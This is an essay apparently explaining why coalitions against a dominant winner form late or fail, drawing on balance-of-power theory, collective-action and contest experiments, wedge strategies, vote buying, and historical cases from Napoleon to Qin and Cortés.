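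The article's claim is correct if balancing means that all the threatened great powers act together, because the four did not all fight France at the same time until August 1813. A researcher who counts any alliance as balancing will instead find it in almost every war on the list. The first definition is more useful for judging what could stop Napoleon, since three powers had already tried and failed.

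The change began when Napoleon led more than half a million men into Russia in 1812 and lost most of them. At the end of December, the commander of the Prussian troops who had marched with him signed a truce with the Russians on his own authority. The Prussian king allied with Russia two months later. The largest coalition thus came together when Napoleon had just become much weaker. This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory in which growing power provokes growing resistance. It makes more sense if states had wanted to resist for years and were waiting until they thought it would work.

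Napoleon, though, raised a new army and won two battles in May 1813. Austria offered to mediate. Its foreign minister, Metternich, was reluctant to see France crushed, since a complete Russian victory could leave Austria under Russian domination. Austria entered the war only when Napoleon refused to accept terms. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao, 2020) describes a motive that may apply here, and gives the Napoleonic Wars as an example. A state on one side of a central power may join a war already under way on the other side, because the result there will change its own bargaining position. If Austria had waited, it would have had to deal with whoever won.

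The allies had also learned how to fight Napoleon. They agreed that an army facing him in person should retreat while the others attacked his marshals. In October 1813 they gathered more than 300,000 men at Leipzig and defeated him. Bavaria, which he had made a kingdom, had changed sides about a week before. In the treaty of Chaumont in March 1814, the four powers each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace. The treaty addressed the main weakness of the earlier coalitions, which had broken up through separate peaces, but only the allies' own interest held them to it.

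Another explanation puts less weight on the defeat in Russia. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that the other powers concluded, after repeated attempts, that they couldn't live with Napoleon on any terms. Austria had made peace with France four times between 1797 and 1809 and had given up territory each time. By 1813 the other powers had little reason to trust a generous offer from Napoleon. He had the same difficulty as the players with 9 votes in Wuhan, though his took more than a decade to develop.

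Both explanations are probably needed. Distrust had built up well before 1812, but Austria and Prussia still marched with Napoleon that year because they had no reasonable chance of success against him. If so, a long winning record protects an actor even from those who hate it, and one very visible defeat can lead them all to turn on it at once. This inference rests on a single case, and an unusual one, because Napoleon's losing streak began with the loss of half a million men.

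### Where the conqueror won

Napoleon's failure fits a European pattern in which nobody has dominated the whole continent for long. *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth, examines whether this pattern is typical. Its studies cover more than 2,000 years of other state systems, including the ancient Middle East, Greece, Rome, India, China and the Americas before and after European conquest. They find that one state often came to dominate the others, and that balance was not the normal condition to which these systems kept returning.

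Rivals did sometimes unite in these systems. In 853 BC, a coalition that included Damascus, Hamath and Israel fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar, in what is now Syria, and seems to have stopped its advance. The coalition held for several years and then broke up, and in the next century Assyria conquered most of the region. The Babylonians and Medes destroyed the Assyrian empire at the end of the seventh century BC. Proponents of balancing could count this as a success, but Assyria had conquered Damascus and Israel long before then.

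Balancing can also go wrong when states counter the nearest threat by strengthening a larger one. Around 200 BC, the Greek states of Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon, which was close by and expanding. This was sensible by Walt's theory, because Rome was further away and had shown less interest in ruling them. But Rome defeated Macedon and then the Seleucid king Antiochus III, and within a few decades no state in the eastern Mediterranean could resist it. Balancing also failed in China, where the state of Qin conquered all its main rivals by 221 BC.

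Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth thought that a conqueror's success depended heavily on administration. Conquerors who could tax and govern new territory grew stronger with each victory, while those who couldn't were soon overstretched. They also noticed that balances lasted longer where new powers kept arriving from outside the old system. Both factors helped preserve the balance in Europe, where states were hard to absorb and Britain and Russia could draw on resources from beyond the continent.

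A lasting hierarchy doesn't always mean that balancing has failed. In the same volume, David Kang examined East Asia between 1300 and 1900, when China was usually far stronger than Korea, Vietnam or Japan. For long periods its neighbours accepted China's higher rank, sent tribute and kept their own governments. They had little reason to form a coalition against a power that mostly left them alone, although Vietnam fought off a Chinese occupation in the 1420s.

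The volume's cases are too few, too different from each other and often too poorly documented to give a reliable failure rate for balancing, but they do rule out the idea that balancing nearly always works. Nexon's review of this debate, *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, suggests that scholars might rescue only a "weak" variant of the theory, and would do better to study balancing as something that needs explaining.

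### Why the leading sea power has so many friends

The leading land power in Europe could expect a hostile coalition if it grew strong enough. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that coalitions against the world's leading naval powers were much rarer over the same five centuries. These coalitions became fewer and smaller as naval power became more concentrated, and other great powers allied with the leader more often than against it.

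Their explanation is that sea powers mainly want access to markets. A large navy can blockade a port, but it can't occupy a capital and annex the country. Land powers have more to gain from taking a neighbour's territory, and their armies can reach it without crossing the sea.

Potential challengers may also find it too expensive to catch up with the leader. *Sea Power*, an economic study of more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, attributes the concentration of naval power to the high fixed costs of fighting at sea. Expense explains why states don't compete with the leader, but not why they would ally with it. That is easier to understand if they find the leader useful against a more threatening neighbour.

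The most discussed case of the past few decades is that of the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when it had a lead that no state had enjoyed in modern times. Waltz expected other powers to balance against it eventually, but thought that balance-of-power theory couldn't predict when, which makes the prediction very hard to prove wrong. Meanwhile NATO, the main alliance led by the United States, grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024.

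Levy and Thompson argue that the theory was never meant for a global sea power, so the lack of a coalition against the United States, which puzzled many scholars, should not be surprising. Walt's version of the theory also accounts for it, since most strong states didn't regard the United States as a serious threat. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed outside NATO throughout the Cold War, applied to join in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia was much weaker than the United States, but it bordered Finland and had just attacked another neighbour.

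Neither explanation covers what would happen if the leader began to behave differently. The alliances depend partly on the allies' belief that the United States doesn't want their territory and will defend them. If they stopped believing this, Walt's theory would predict more balancing, even with no change in the distribution of power.

### Soft balancing

Some scholars argued that states were already resisting the United States, but by quieter means. In 2005 Robert Pape and T. V. Paul described "soft balancing", in which states use diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to make a stronger state's plans more difficult and expensive. States choose these methods because an arms race or a hostile alliance would be hopeless or too dangerous. Pape's definition covered non-military tools used to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" aggressive American military policies.

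Their main example was the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed it at the United Nations, and the United States failed to get the Security Council resolution it wanted. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil. The United States invaded anyway, but its army had to give up its plan for a large northern front.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth objected that governments oppose American policies for many ordinary reasons, such as protecting economic interests, pleasing voters, or simply thinking the policy is a mistake. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, campaigned for re-election in 2002 on his opposition to the war. Turkey's parliament voted 264 to 250 in favor of the American request, which failed only because abstentions left it short of the required majority. Public opinion and worries about the Kurds in northern Iraq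 seem enough to explain that result, and it is difficult to see it as a national decision to restrain American power.

The objection is a good one because calling an act soft balancing makes a claim about a government's motives. Proving that claim requires showing that the government would have behaved differently if the same policy had come from a weaker country. Thomas Mowle and David Sacko more bluntly called soft balancing "balancing that does not balance at all", since it leaves the strong state as strong as before.

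That second complaint matters less outside military affairs. Countries may eventually need an army to oppose an army, but a politician who depends on votes can lose because enough people refuse to cooperate. Opponents in a legislature often need only to delay, obstruct procedurally or withhold a vote. These tactics take little effort, and nobody has to announce a coalition. As in the Iraq case, motives are hard for an observer to judge, because a member who votes against a serial winner's bill may only dislike the bill.

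American foreign-policy analysts still disagree about whether dominance leads other states to oppose the dominant power. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank that favours restraint, describes two positions. Supporters of American primacy regard global dominance as stable and desirable, while advocates of restraint think pursuing it leads to overextension and provokes other powers to balance. China's military growth since the 1990s and its closer relations with Russia give the case for restraint some support. But both countries also have territorial aims near their borders that would put them in conflict with the United States even if it did not seek global dominance.

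## Why counter-coalitions come late or not at all

The other great powers took more than twenty years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Levy and Thompson found that European states generally held back until a land power was close to dominating the continent. Before rivals can unite, they have to recognise that the winner's repeated success isn't just luck. They then have to commit resources to resisting and trust one another enough to fight on the same side. Meanwhile, some may join the winner, which leaves fewer to resist.

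### Telling skill from luck

A calculation with invented numbers shows how slowly a record of wins reveals that an actor is unusually skilled. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actors are so skilled that they win 90 percent of their contests, and that the other 990 win half.

| Straight wins | Skilled actors with this record | Ordinary actors with this record | Chance that such an actor is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
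| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 30.9 | 16% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 78% |

Rivals who united against anyone with five straight wins would pick the wrong target about five times in six. After ten wins they would usually be right, but by then they would have lost ten times. How much this wait matters depends on how often contests occur. A legislature can hold ten votes in a week, while ten general elections take about forty years.

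More suspicious rivals would react sooner, but they would also attack more actors who had merely been lucky. If they believed from the start that one actor in ten was skilled, then after five wins they would put the chance that the winner was skilled at 68 percent.

An actor can delay suspicion by losing on purpose. With these numbers, each win multiplies the odds that an actor is skilled by 1.8 and each loss divides them by 5, so one loss cancels almost three wins. Rivals who saw ten wins and two losses would put the chance that the actor is skilled at only 13 percent. If an actor deliberately lost two contests it didn't care about, its rivals would need to see about six more wins to become as suspicious as they were before. An actor can also hide its wins. If five of its ten victories were private deals that nobody else noticed, rivals would put the chance at 16 percent. Rivals could protect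 themselves by giving more weight to important contests, but they would have to know what the actor really wanted.

Real rivals don't know how common skilled actors are or how often they win. A long streak can also come from early luck, if the first few wins bring money and followers that make later wins easier. A lucky actor may then be just as hard to stop as a skilled one, so rivals could spend years arguing about its talent when the answer may make little difference to the threat they face.

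Scholars of international relations have mostly worried about whether states can judge a rising power's intentions. In *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, Savic and Shirkey (2017) conclude from formal models that uncertainty about its capabilities does more to hinder states that might balance against it. If so, rivals will be slower to balance against skill than against a large army, because skill is harder to observe. They use cases from the 1930s to illustrate the models, so this is more a theoretical result than a historical finding.

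### Leaving it to the others

Rivals who agree about the danger may still each prefer that someone else deal with it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a leader has ten rivals, and stopping the leader is worth 60 to each, whether or not they helped. A rival that resists loses 10 and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points.

| Number of others who resist | Payoff from resisting | Payoff from staying out |
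|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 9 | 50 | 54 |

A rival who resists gives up 10 for an extra chance of success that is worth only 6 to itself, so it does better by staying out whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody resists and everyone gets nothing, although each would have had 50 if all had resisted.

Olson thought small groups would find the free-rider problem easier to overcome. *Fight Alone or Together?* (Ke 2013) points out that later theorists confirmed this for some settings but not for others. It depends on what victory brings. If the rivals divide the gains, each one's share shrinks as the group grows. For example, if stopping the leader frees 600 units, five rivals would get 120 each. A contribution would then be worth 12 to the rival who makes it, and each would resist the leader. But if the rivals are fighting to avoid domination, one rival's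 freedom doesn't shrink because others are free too, so a larger group doesn't have this disadvantage.

Among states, free riding takes the form of buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder argue that it depends on whether governments believe attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914 most European leaders expected short wars in which an ally could collapse within weeks, so their governments tied themselves to their allies almost unconditionally and planned to fight at once. Christensen and Snyder call this chain-ganging. When Austria mobilised part of its army in late 1912, France's defence minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia was doing too little in response.

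By the late 1930s, leaders remembered the trenches of the First World War and expected any attack to stall, so it seemed safe to let others fight first. Stalin said in 1939 that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire, meaning it would not fight for their benefit. But attackers were stronger in 1939 than most people thought. In 1914 most people had made the opposite mistake and underestimated defenders.

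The argument probably extends to other contests. Politicians who think they can reverse a defeat at the next election have a reason to wait, but they have a reason to hurry if the next defeat might be final, for example because the winner plans to rewrite the electoral law. In *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, Richey applies the theory to American allies in Asia and expects them to pass the buck in a conflict with China because defence has the advantage there.

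Savic and Shirkey disagree with this account of the 1930s. They argue that states more often postpone balancing than leave it to another state. A government that postpones expects to act later, perhaps with better information or more weapons, while one that passes the buck hopes never to act. The two look the same from outside for years, and the government itself may not have decided which it is doing.

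### Divided at home

The members of a party or government have to agree with each other before it can agree with anyone else. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) uses "underbalancing" for cases in which threatened states fail to see a danger, choose not to react, or respond in "paltry and imprudent ways". He thinks fragmented states are the most likely to underbalance.

Schweller's later book of the same name looks at four conditions inside a state. Its leaders may disagree about whether a threat exists, or they may be too busy fighting each other to act on it. Society may be split. The government may be so insecure that it is afraid to raise taxes or recruit more soldiers. Disagreement among leaders mainly reduces a state's willingness to balance, while a split society or an insecure government reduces its ability.

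Britain and France between the world wars are Schweller's main examples. British leaders put domestic recovery ahead of rearmament, and the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, stood to gain politically from a peaceful settlement with Germany. Class and ideological conflict divided France, whose political system produced weak governments.

In a review for E-International Relations, R. McKay Stangler objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight. By Schweller's definition, a state underbalances only if the aggressor cannot be appeased and the state's own efforts are essential to stopping it. Nobody in 1936 could be sure of either condition. A government that reacts to every possible threat also makes mistakes, and Schweller warns that treating a state with limited aims as a would-be conqueror may turn it into one.

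Scholars cite the same few years of British and French policy as evidence for misjudged military technology, deliberate delay and domestic division. All three may have contributed, but these cases can't show which matters most because they fit all three explanations.

### Quarrels over the prize

Allies who are willing to fight still have to divide what they win. Economists studied this problem with a contest in which two allies, A and B, face a third player, C, for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. Each player decides how many tokens to spend, and nobody gets them back. A side's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. If A and B spend 30 each and C spends 60, each side has a 50% chance.

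The table shows what players should spend if they care only about money.

| | A and B together | C | Chance that C loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete separately | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| A and B are allies and split the prize | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| A and B are allies and must fight over the prize | 18 | 72 | 20% |

The allies spend little because each gets only half the prize and benefits from its partner's spending as much as from its own. If they have to fight each other after beating C, each should spend 112.5 tokens on that fight. This reduces the value of beating C from 225 to 112.5 tokens for each ally, so they spend even less against C.

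On these figures, C is safer against an alliance than against two separate opponents. This is peculiar to the game, where each opponent's spending counts against C whether or not they are allied. In a real war, armies that fight separately may lose one after another to an enemy they could have beaten together. The experiments therefore measure the drawbacks of an alliance but not its main benefit.

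People overspend in such contests even when they have allies, but they spend much less than when they compete alone. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) had 231 participants play both with and without alliances. When the computer decided who was allied, the allies spent about 52 tokens each, twice the predicted amount, and won 47 percent of the time. Players in the same roles spent an average of 136 tokens when all three competed separately.

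When A and B could vote on whether to form an alliance, allies spent more, about 63 tokens each. But C also spent more against them, and they won only 48 percent of the time. Players who had spent heavily when competing alone tended to vote against an alliance, with good reason. When chance allied a player who wanted the alliance with one who didn't, the reluctant player spent 87 tokens and the willing one 50. In the published version, Herbst and colleagues conclude that weakly motivated players join to free-ride on strongly motivated ones. A serial winner's most determined opponents may therefore be the hardest to recruit into a counter-coalition.

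In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) let victorious allies choose between sharing the prize and fighting over it. If either ally wanted to fight, they usually fought. In the basic version, allies who chose peace split the prize equally. In another version, a random draw after the victory decided which ally was offered 70 percent and which was offered 30. Even the smaller share was 135 tokens, more than the 112.5 an ally should earn on average by fighting.

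Victorious allies fought each other in 24 percent of cases under the equal split and in 54.5 percent under the unequal one. Players with the small share were much more likely than those with the large share to choose a fight. Players spent an average of 165 tokens in these fights, which left each with an expected gain of only 60.

The allies seem to have anticipated this. In the later rounds, each spent about 17 fewer tokens against C under the unequal split than the typical 54 under the equal one. Over the whole experiment, the allies beat C in 42 percent of rounds under the unequal split, compared with 48 percent under the equal one.

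Promises to share didn't help. In another version with an equal split, allies had to announce publicly, before facing C, whether they would share. They promised to share 89 percent of the time, but victorious allies still fought in 25 percent of cases. Allies whose partner announced a fight spent about 31 tokens less against C. Free riding also made fights more likely. The more an ally had spent compared with its partner, the more likely it was to choose a fight afterwards.

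In a related experiment, the allies had to fight each other over the prize. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) reports that the coming fight reduced the allies' joint effort, and that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. An early draft of the paper, based on 240 participants, found neither effect, so both may be modest.

One remedy is to give each ally a share of the prize in proportion to what it spent, which removes the reason to free-ride. Ke tried this with 216 participants and found that lone players who faced a pair often gave up or spent much less than they did against two separate opponents. Real coalitions would have trouble copying this rule because they would need a common measure of what each member gave. The allies of 1813, for example, would have had to compare British money with Russian soldiers.

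### When joining pays better than resisting

While its rivals hesitate, a leader can recruit some of them. Suppose a rival gains 40 by joining the leader, whatever happens. A rival that resists gains 100 if the resistance succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. The chance of success equals the share of rivals who resist.

| Expected share of rivals who resist | Average payoff from resisting | Payoff from joining the leader |
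|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 40 |
| 60% | 52 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 28 | 40 |
| 20% | 4 | 40 |

In Olson's example, staying out was always better. Here a rival's best choice depends on what the others do. It will resist if it expects more than half of them to resist, and join the leader if it expects more than half to give in. The same rivals with the same interests can therefore end up on either side. A winning streak may tip them toward the leader simply by making each expect the others to give in.

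The leader can also raise the tipping point. If it increases the reward for joining from 40 to 64, or the penalty for failed resistance from 20 to 100, rivals will resist only if they expect 70 percent of the others to do the same. But a leader who already has enough support has little reason to keep rewarding new supporters, as Riker's size principle implies. Rivals who think the leader will win therefore do best to join early, while the leader still values their help, and gradual joining can become a rush.

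Some rivals neither join the leader nor resist it. Savic and Shirkey call this hiding, which means recognising a threat and deliberately doing nothing about it. In their account, the smaller states of East Central Europe responded to Germany in the 1930s with a disastrous mixture of hiding and bandwagoning. In the example above, a rival who hides reduces the chance of successful resistance as much as one who joins the leader.

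Rivals also differ in how many others must resist before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person. Suppose one of ten rivals will resist alone, another will resist if at least one other does, the next if at least two others do, and so on up to nine. The first starts, the second follows, and eventually all ten resist. Now suppose the second rival needs two others instead of one. The first rival resists alone and nobody follows. The two groups would look almost identical in an opinion poll, so an observer could easily mistake a group that is about to resist for one that is not.

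### What speeds a coalition up

A shared shock can change everyone's expectations at once. In the 1860s Brazil and Argentina were old rivals with serious divisions at home, and Schweller counts their weak response to a well-armed Paraguay as underbalancing. Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil in 1864 and Argentina in 1865, and the two then allied with Uruguay and eventually destroyed his army. According to Stangler's review, Schweller thinks López still saw Argentina as the divided country it had been in the 1850s.

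A shock can also help the rivals, as Napoleon's defeat in Russia did. Prussia, Austria and Bavaria then turned against him one after another, much as in Granovetter's example, although each also bargained for its own advantage.

A rival with more at stake than the others can overcome free riding by organising them. In the example based on Olson, a rival for whom stopping the leader is worth 120 gains 12 by spending 10, so it will resist even if nobody else does. It can also pay the others to help, because each of them loses only 4 by resisting and each one who resists is worth 12 to the organiser. Britain did this against France by subsidising its continental allies. It helped that Britain's army was too small to conquer them afterwards, since a richer and more dangerous organiser might have frightened them more than Napoleon did.

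Someone still has to move first, which can be risky. *How Alliances Form and Conflict Ensues* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which groups of four had about a minute and a half to form friendly or hostile links. Three players who allied against the fourth could take its resources, at some cost to themselves. In the groups that ended this way, the first player attacked became the victim 73 percent of the time. The first hostile link was public, so the others could see at once whom to join against.

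Players who attacked first ran a considerable risk of becoming the victim themselves, and on average attacking first was not worthwhile, so everyone would rather have attacked second. All four players began as equals, so the experiment shows how quickly a group can settle on a target but not whether it would choose the strongest member. If the strongest member attacked first, it might be able to turn the group against someone else.

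## How a leader keeps opponents apart

Free riding and mistrust delay counter-coalitions even if the leader does nothing. A leader can also try to prevent, split or weaken an opposing coalition, which scholars call a wedge strategy. Wedge strategies are one part of coalition engineering, which means choosing partners, payments, issues and timing to build winning coalitions and prevent opposing ones.

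In theory, a leader can block a coalition more easily than its rivals can form one. Suppose the leader has 10 units of strength and faces three rivals with 4 each. The rivals are stronger together, but any two of them are weaker than the leader, so all three have to take part. The leader only needs one to stay out. It doesn't need that rival's friendship, and it may not have to give up anything of its own, because it can offer something that belongs to one of the other two. One such deal may also discourage the rest, since many rivals resist only if they expect enough others to join them.

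### Concessions and threats

In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, Crawford (2011) argues that the most effective wedge strategies use selective accommodation, which means making concessions to one possible opponent to isolate another. His main example of an aggressor doing this is Germany in 1939, when Hitler offered Stalin territory in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union stayed out of the alliance that Britain and France wanted. Most of that land belonged to Poland and the Baltic states, so Germany gave up little at the time by offering it.

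Defenders can use the same method. Britain tried to win over Italy in the late 1930s, but this delayed Italy's entry into the war by at most nine months. Italy stayed out when war began in September 1939 and joined Germany the following June. Britain had more success with Spain. Its dictator, Franco, sympathised with Germany, but his country was short of money. Britain and the United States offered economic help if Spain stayed out of the war. Crawford's earlier article, *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41*, calls the British policy a necessary cause of Spain's choice. It also helped that Germany could not easily meet Franco's demands. He wanted French Morocco, but Hitler was unwilling to promise it because Germany needed the French authorities in Africa to keep resisting Britain.

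Crawford thinks concessions usually work better than threats, especially if the leader asks for something modest. Staying neutral is easier for a country than changing sides, and continuing a policy is easier than starting a new one. A threat gives the target a new reason to think the leader is dangerous and may push it closer to its allies.

Germany made this mistake over Morocco. In 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes, and Germany decided to show the French that Britain wouldn't help them. In March 1905 the Kaiser landed at Tangier and declared his support for Moroccan independence. This worked well at first. The French prime minister dismissed his foreign minister and offered to negotiate directly with Germany. But Germany refused and insisted on an international conference, which alarmed the British. Meanwhile, France gave Britain, Russia, Italy and Spain inducements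 to support it. The 1906 conference ended in France's favour, with the agreement Germany had wanted to break stronger than before.

*Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg, 2022) compares nine cases, including this one. Besides rewards and threats, it covers subversion, meaning interference in a country's domestic politics to change its foreign policy.

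| Attempt | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, to split France from Britain, 1904–06 | Coercion | Backfired |
| China, to prevent a US treaty with Taiwan, 1954–55 | Coercion | Backfired |
| United States, to win Egypt from the Soviet Union, 1970s | Coercion, then rewards | Succeeded |
| Russia, to keep Germany neutral over Ukraine, 2014–18 | Rewards, then subversion | Failed |
| Russia, to divide Greece from NATO, 2018–19 | Subversion | Failed |
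| Russia, to divide Turkey from NATO, 2016–19 | Rewards | Succeeded |
| China, to keep a US missile-defence system out of South Korea, 2013–17 | Rewards, then coercion | Mixed |
| China, to weaken Australia's alliance with the US, 2016–21 | Subversion, then coercion | Backfired |
| China, to weaken the Philippines' alliance with the US, 2016–21 | Both at once | Mixed |

Only two of the nine attempts clearly succeeded, and both eventually relied on rewards. The four that used only coercion or subversion all failed, and three of them backfired. Even the successes could be limited. The United States expelled Turkey from its F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, but Turkey remained in NATO.

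Egypt is the most dramatic success. President Sadat's main aim was to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had conquered in 1967. The United States turned down his requests for help while he relied on Soviet troops, and it armed Israel when Egypt attacked in 1973. After the war, the United States arranged an Israeli withdrawal and gave Egypt a lot of money. Wallsh and colleagues attribute the result to reward power, the ability to credibly offer a target what it most wants. The Soviet Union could supply weapons, but only the United States could get Israel to leave the Sinai.

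Yasuhiro Izumikawa disputes the claim that rewards work better. He argues, for example, that the American embargo on China in the 1950s helped split it from the Soviet Union, because China kept asking the Soviets for aid when they were short of resources themselves. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his article, states usually prefer rewards and turn to coercion when they feel gravely threatened and have too little to offer. If so, the comparison in the table is biased against coercion, because leaders tend to use it in the harder cases. That seems a serious objection with only nine cases, though it doesn't explain why coercion so often made things worse for the country that used it.

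### Buying more votes than necessary

A leader can also make its own coalition too expensive to break. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two vote buyers who move one after the other, and the second gets a last chance to attack the first one's majority.

Suppose a leader wants to pass a bill in a body of 101 voters, none of whom will support it unless paid. The leader makes its offers first. A rival sees them and can then spend up to 1 unit to win votes back. Each voter takes the better offer and stays with the leader if the two are equal.

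If the leader pays only 51 of the 101 voters, the rival needs to win back just one of them, so the leader has to give each of the 51 a full unit, for a total of 51 units. If the leader pays all 101, the rival has to win back 51. Giving every voter 1/51 of a unit is then enough, because winning back any 51 would take everything the rival has. The total is 101/51, or about 1.98 units.

The same reasoning works for any number in between. If the leader pays m voters, the remaining 101 − m already oppose the bill, so the rival must win back m − 50. Each payment has to be 1/(m − 50), and the total is m/(m − 50). Paying some voters more than others doesn't help, because the rival would target those paid the least.

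| Voters paid | Votes the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 1 | 51 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 101 | 51 | about 0.02 | 1.98 |

Here surplus members save the leader 96 percent of the cost, whereas Riker regarded them as a burden. But paying everybody isn't always cheapest. Suppose the bill is unpopular, so each voter wants another 0.1 units to support it. Paying all 101 would then cost about 12.1 units and paying 51 would cost 56.1. The cheapest coalition has 72 members and costs about 10.5. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) worked out exactly when a bare majority or the whole body is cheapest, and found that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions was wrong.

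A vote buyer can have reason to bribe more people than it needs even without a rival. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models a buyer who doesn't know how much each committee member would mind if a proposal passed. To be certain of winning when everyone votes at once, the buyer has to bribe at least 50 percent more members than the number of votes required, or at least 77 members when 51 votes are required.

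Even after the fall from 51 to 1.98, the leader still needs almost twice the rival's budget. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, calculate the required ratio for different voting rules. With three voters and majority rule, it is 1.5, because the leader must offer each voter half a unit so that buying any two costs the rival a full unit. For larger odd numbers of voters, the ratio rises towards 2. The leader also has to know the rival's budget. If it prepares for a rival with 1 unit and the rival has 1.1, the rival can buy 51 votes and defeat the bill, while the leader still owes money to the 50 voters who stayed loyal.

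Much of this disadvantage comes from having to move first. Le Breton and colleagues cite work by Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky in which both sides can keep raising their offers. If the voters have no preferences of their own, the side with the bigger budget wins. In that case, being able to answer the rival's bids reduces the leader's disadvantage, but the leader still needs the bigger budget to win.

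A leader with no rival bidder can in theory do far better. Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines a developer who wants to build on a green space that three neighbours own together. Suppose that approval takes two votes and that each neighbour would lose 10 if the plan went ahead. The developer promises each of them 11 for a yes vote, but only if that vote is decisive.

If the other two neighbours vote the same way, a neighbour's own vote doesn't change the outcome. If they split, voting yes passes the plan and brings a loss of 10 and a payment of 11. Voting yes is therefore never worse than voting no and sometimes better, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer pays nothing and each neighbour loses 10.

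The scheme works only if the neighbours believe the developer would pay. They could defeat it with a binding agreement to vote no, but an informal promise wouldn't help, because each would still have the same reason to vote yes. Requiring unanimity would also protect them, because every yes vote would then be decisive if the plan passed, and the developer would have to pay all three. Dal Bó also thinks secret ballots protect voters in general elections, because a buyer can't see how each person voted and so can't pay them accordingly.

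Such offers are probably less useful to someone who has to win repeatedly, because neighbours who each lost 10 this way would quickly agree on a new voting rule before the next developer arrived.

### Qin and the other six states

In the mid-fourth century BC, Qin was one of seven large states that fought each other in what is now China. By 221 BC it had conquered the other six, although they had seen the danger and tried many times to unite. Chinese writers called their alliances against Qin "vertical", because they ran from north to south, and called alignments with Qin "horizontal".

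In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Victoria Hui asks why checks and balances survived in early modern Europe but failed in ancient China. She answers that theorists have studied what stops a conqueror but neglected how a conqueror can respond. Balancing was at first the main pattern in China too, according to her *The Dynamics of International Politics in Ancient China* (2010). Qin overcame it by dividing its opponents, using ruthless tactics and reforming itself. From 356 BC, its minister Shang Yang registered the population, made men liable for military service and gave soldiers land and rank for killing enemies. Qin could therefore field very large armies by the time it needed to exploit its opponents' divisions.

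Five states attacked Qin together in 318 BC and failed. A few years later, Qin wanted to separate Chu, its large southern neighbour, from Qi in the east. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin's envoy Zhang Yi promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was roughly 400 metres) if he broke with Qi. The king did so, but when his messenger came for the land, Zhang Yi said he had offered six *li*. Chu attacked Qin in anger, without its former ally, and lost badly.

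Qin wasn't always successful. Between 298 and 296 BC, Qi led an alliance with Han and Wei that broke through the pass protecting Qin and forced it to return some land. But Qi then frightened its own neighbours by annexing the smaller state of Song in 286 BC. In 284 BC Qin joined other states in a counter-coalition, led by Yan, that nearly destroyed Qi, the rival best placed to resist Qin.

Qin followed a policy of befriending distant states and attacking nearby ones. When it fought Zhao at Changping in 260 BC, Zhao asked Qi for grain and Qi refused. Qin's agents also spread rumours that helped persuade the king of Zhao to replace a cautious general with a reckless one, whose army Qin destroyed. Wei and Chu came to Zhao's rescue three years later, when Qin was besieging its capital, and in 247 BC a prince of Wei led five states to another victory over Qin. Qin then spent heavily to have people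 tell the king of Wei that the prince wanted his throne, and the king dismissed him. The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008) counts such bribery and deception among the main reasons for Qin's success.

Some of these stories probably exaggerate what clever talk could do. Sima Qian wrote more than a century after the conquest and drew on tales about travelling advisers. It's also hard to separate the effects of Qin's diplomacy from those of its army. *Balancing in Ancient China* attributes the difference from Europe to Qin's strategies, but after 260 BC Qin might have beaten most of its neighbours even without bribing anyone. The diplomacy seems to have mattered most in the decades before that, when an alliance of three states could still beat Qin but usually broke up afterwards.

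### Who was using whom in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, fell to an army of fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. Some estimates put the allies at 200,000. If resources are what an observer can count beforehand, Cortés is one of the clearest historical examples of a serial winner.

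The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities, the strongest being Tenochtitlan, that took tribute from hundreds of towns. At Cempoala, near the coast, Cortés encouraged the local ruler to arrest the empire's tribute collectors. He then secretly released two of them and sent them to the emperor, Moctezuma, with assurances of friendship. He later wrote to the Spanish king that he had been glad to find the people of the country divided, and that he had negotiated with each side without the other's knowledge.

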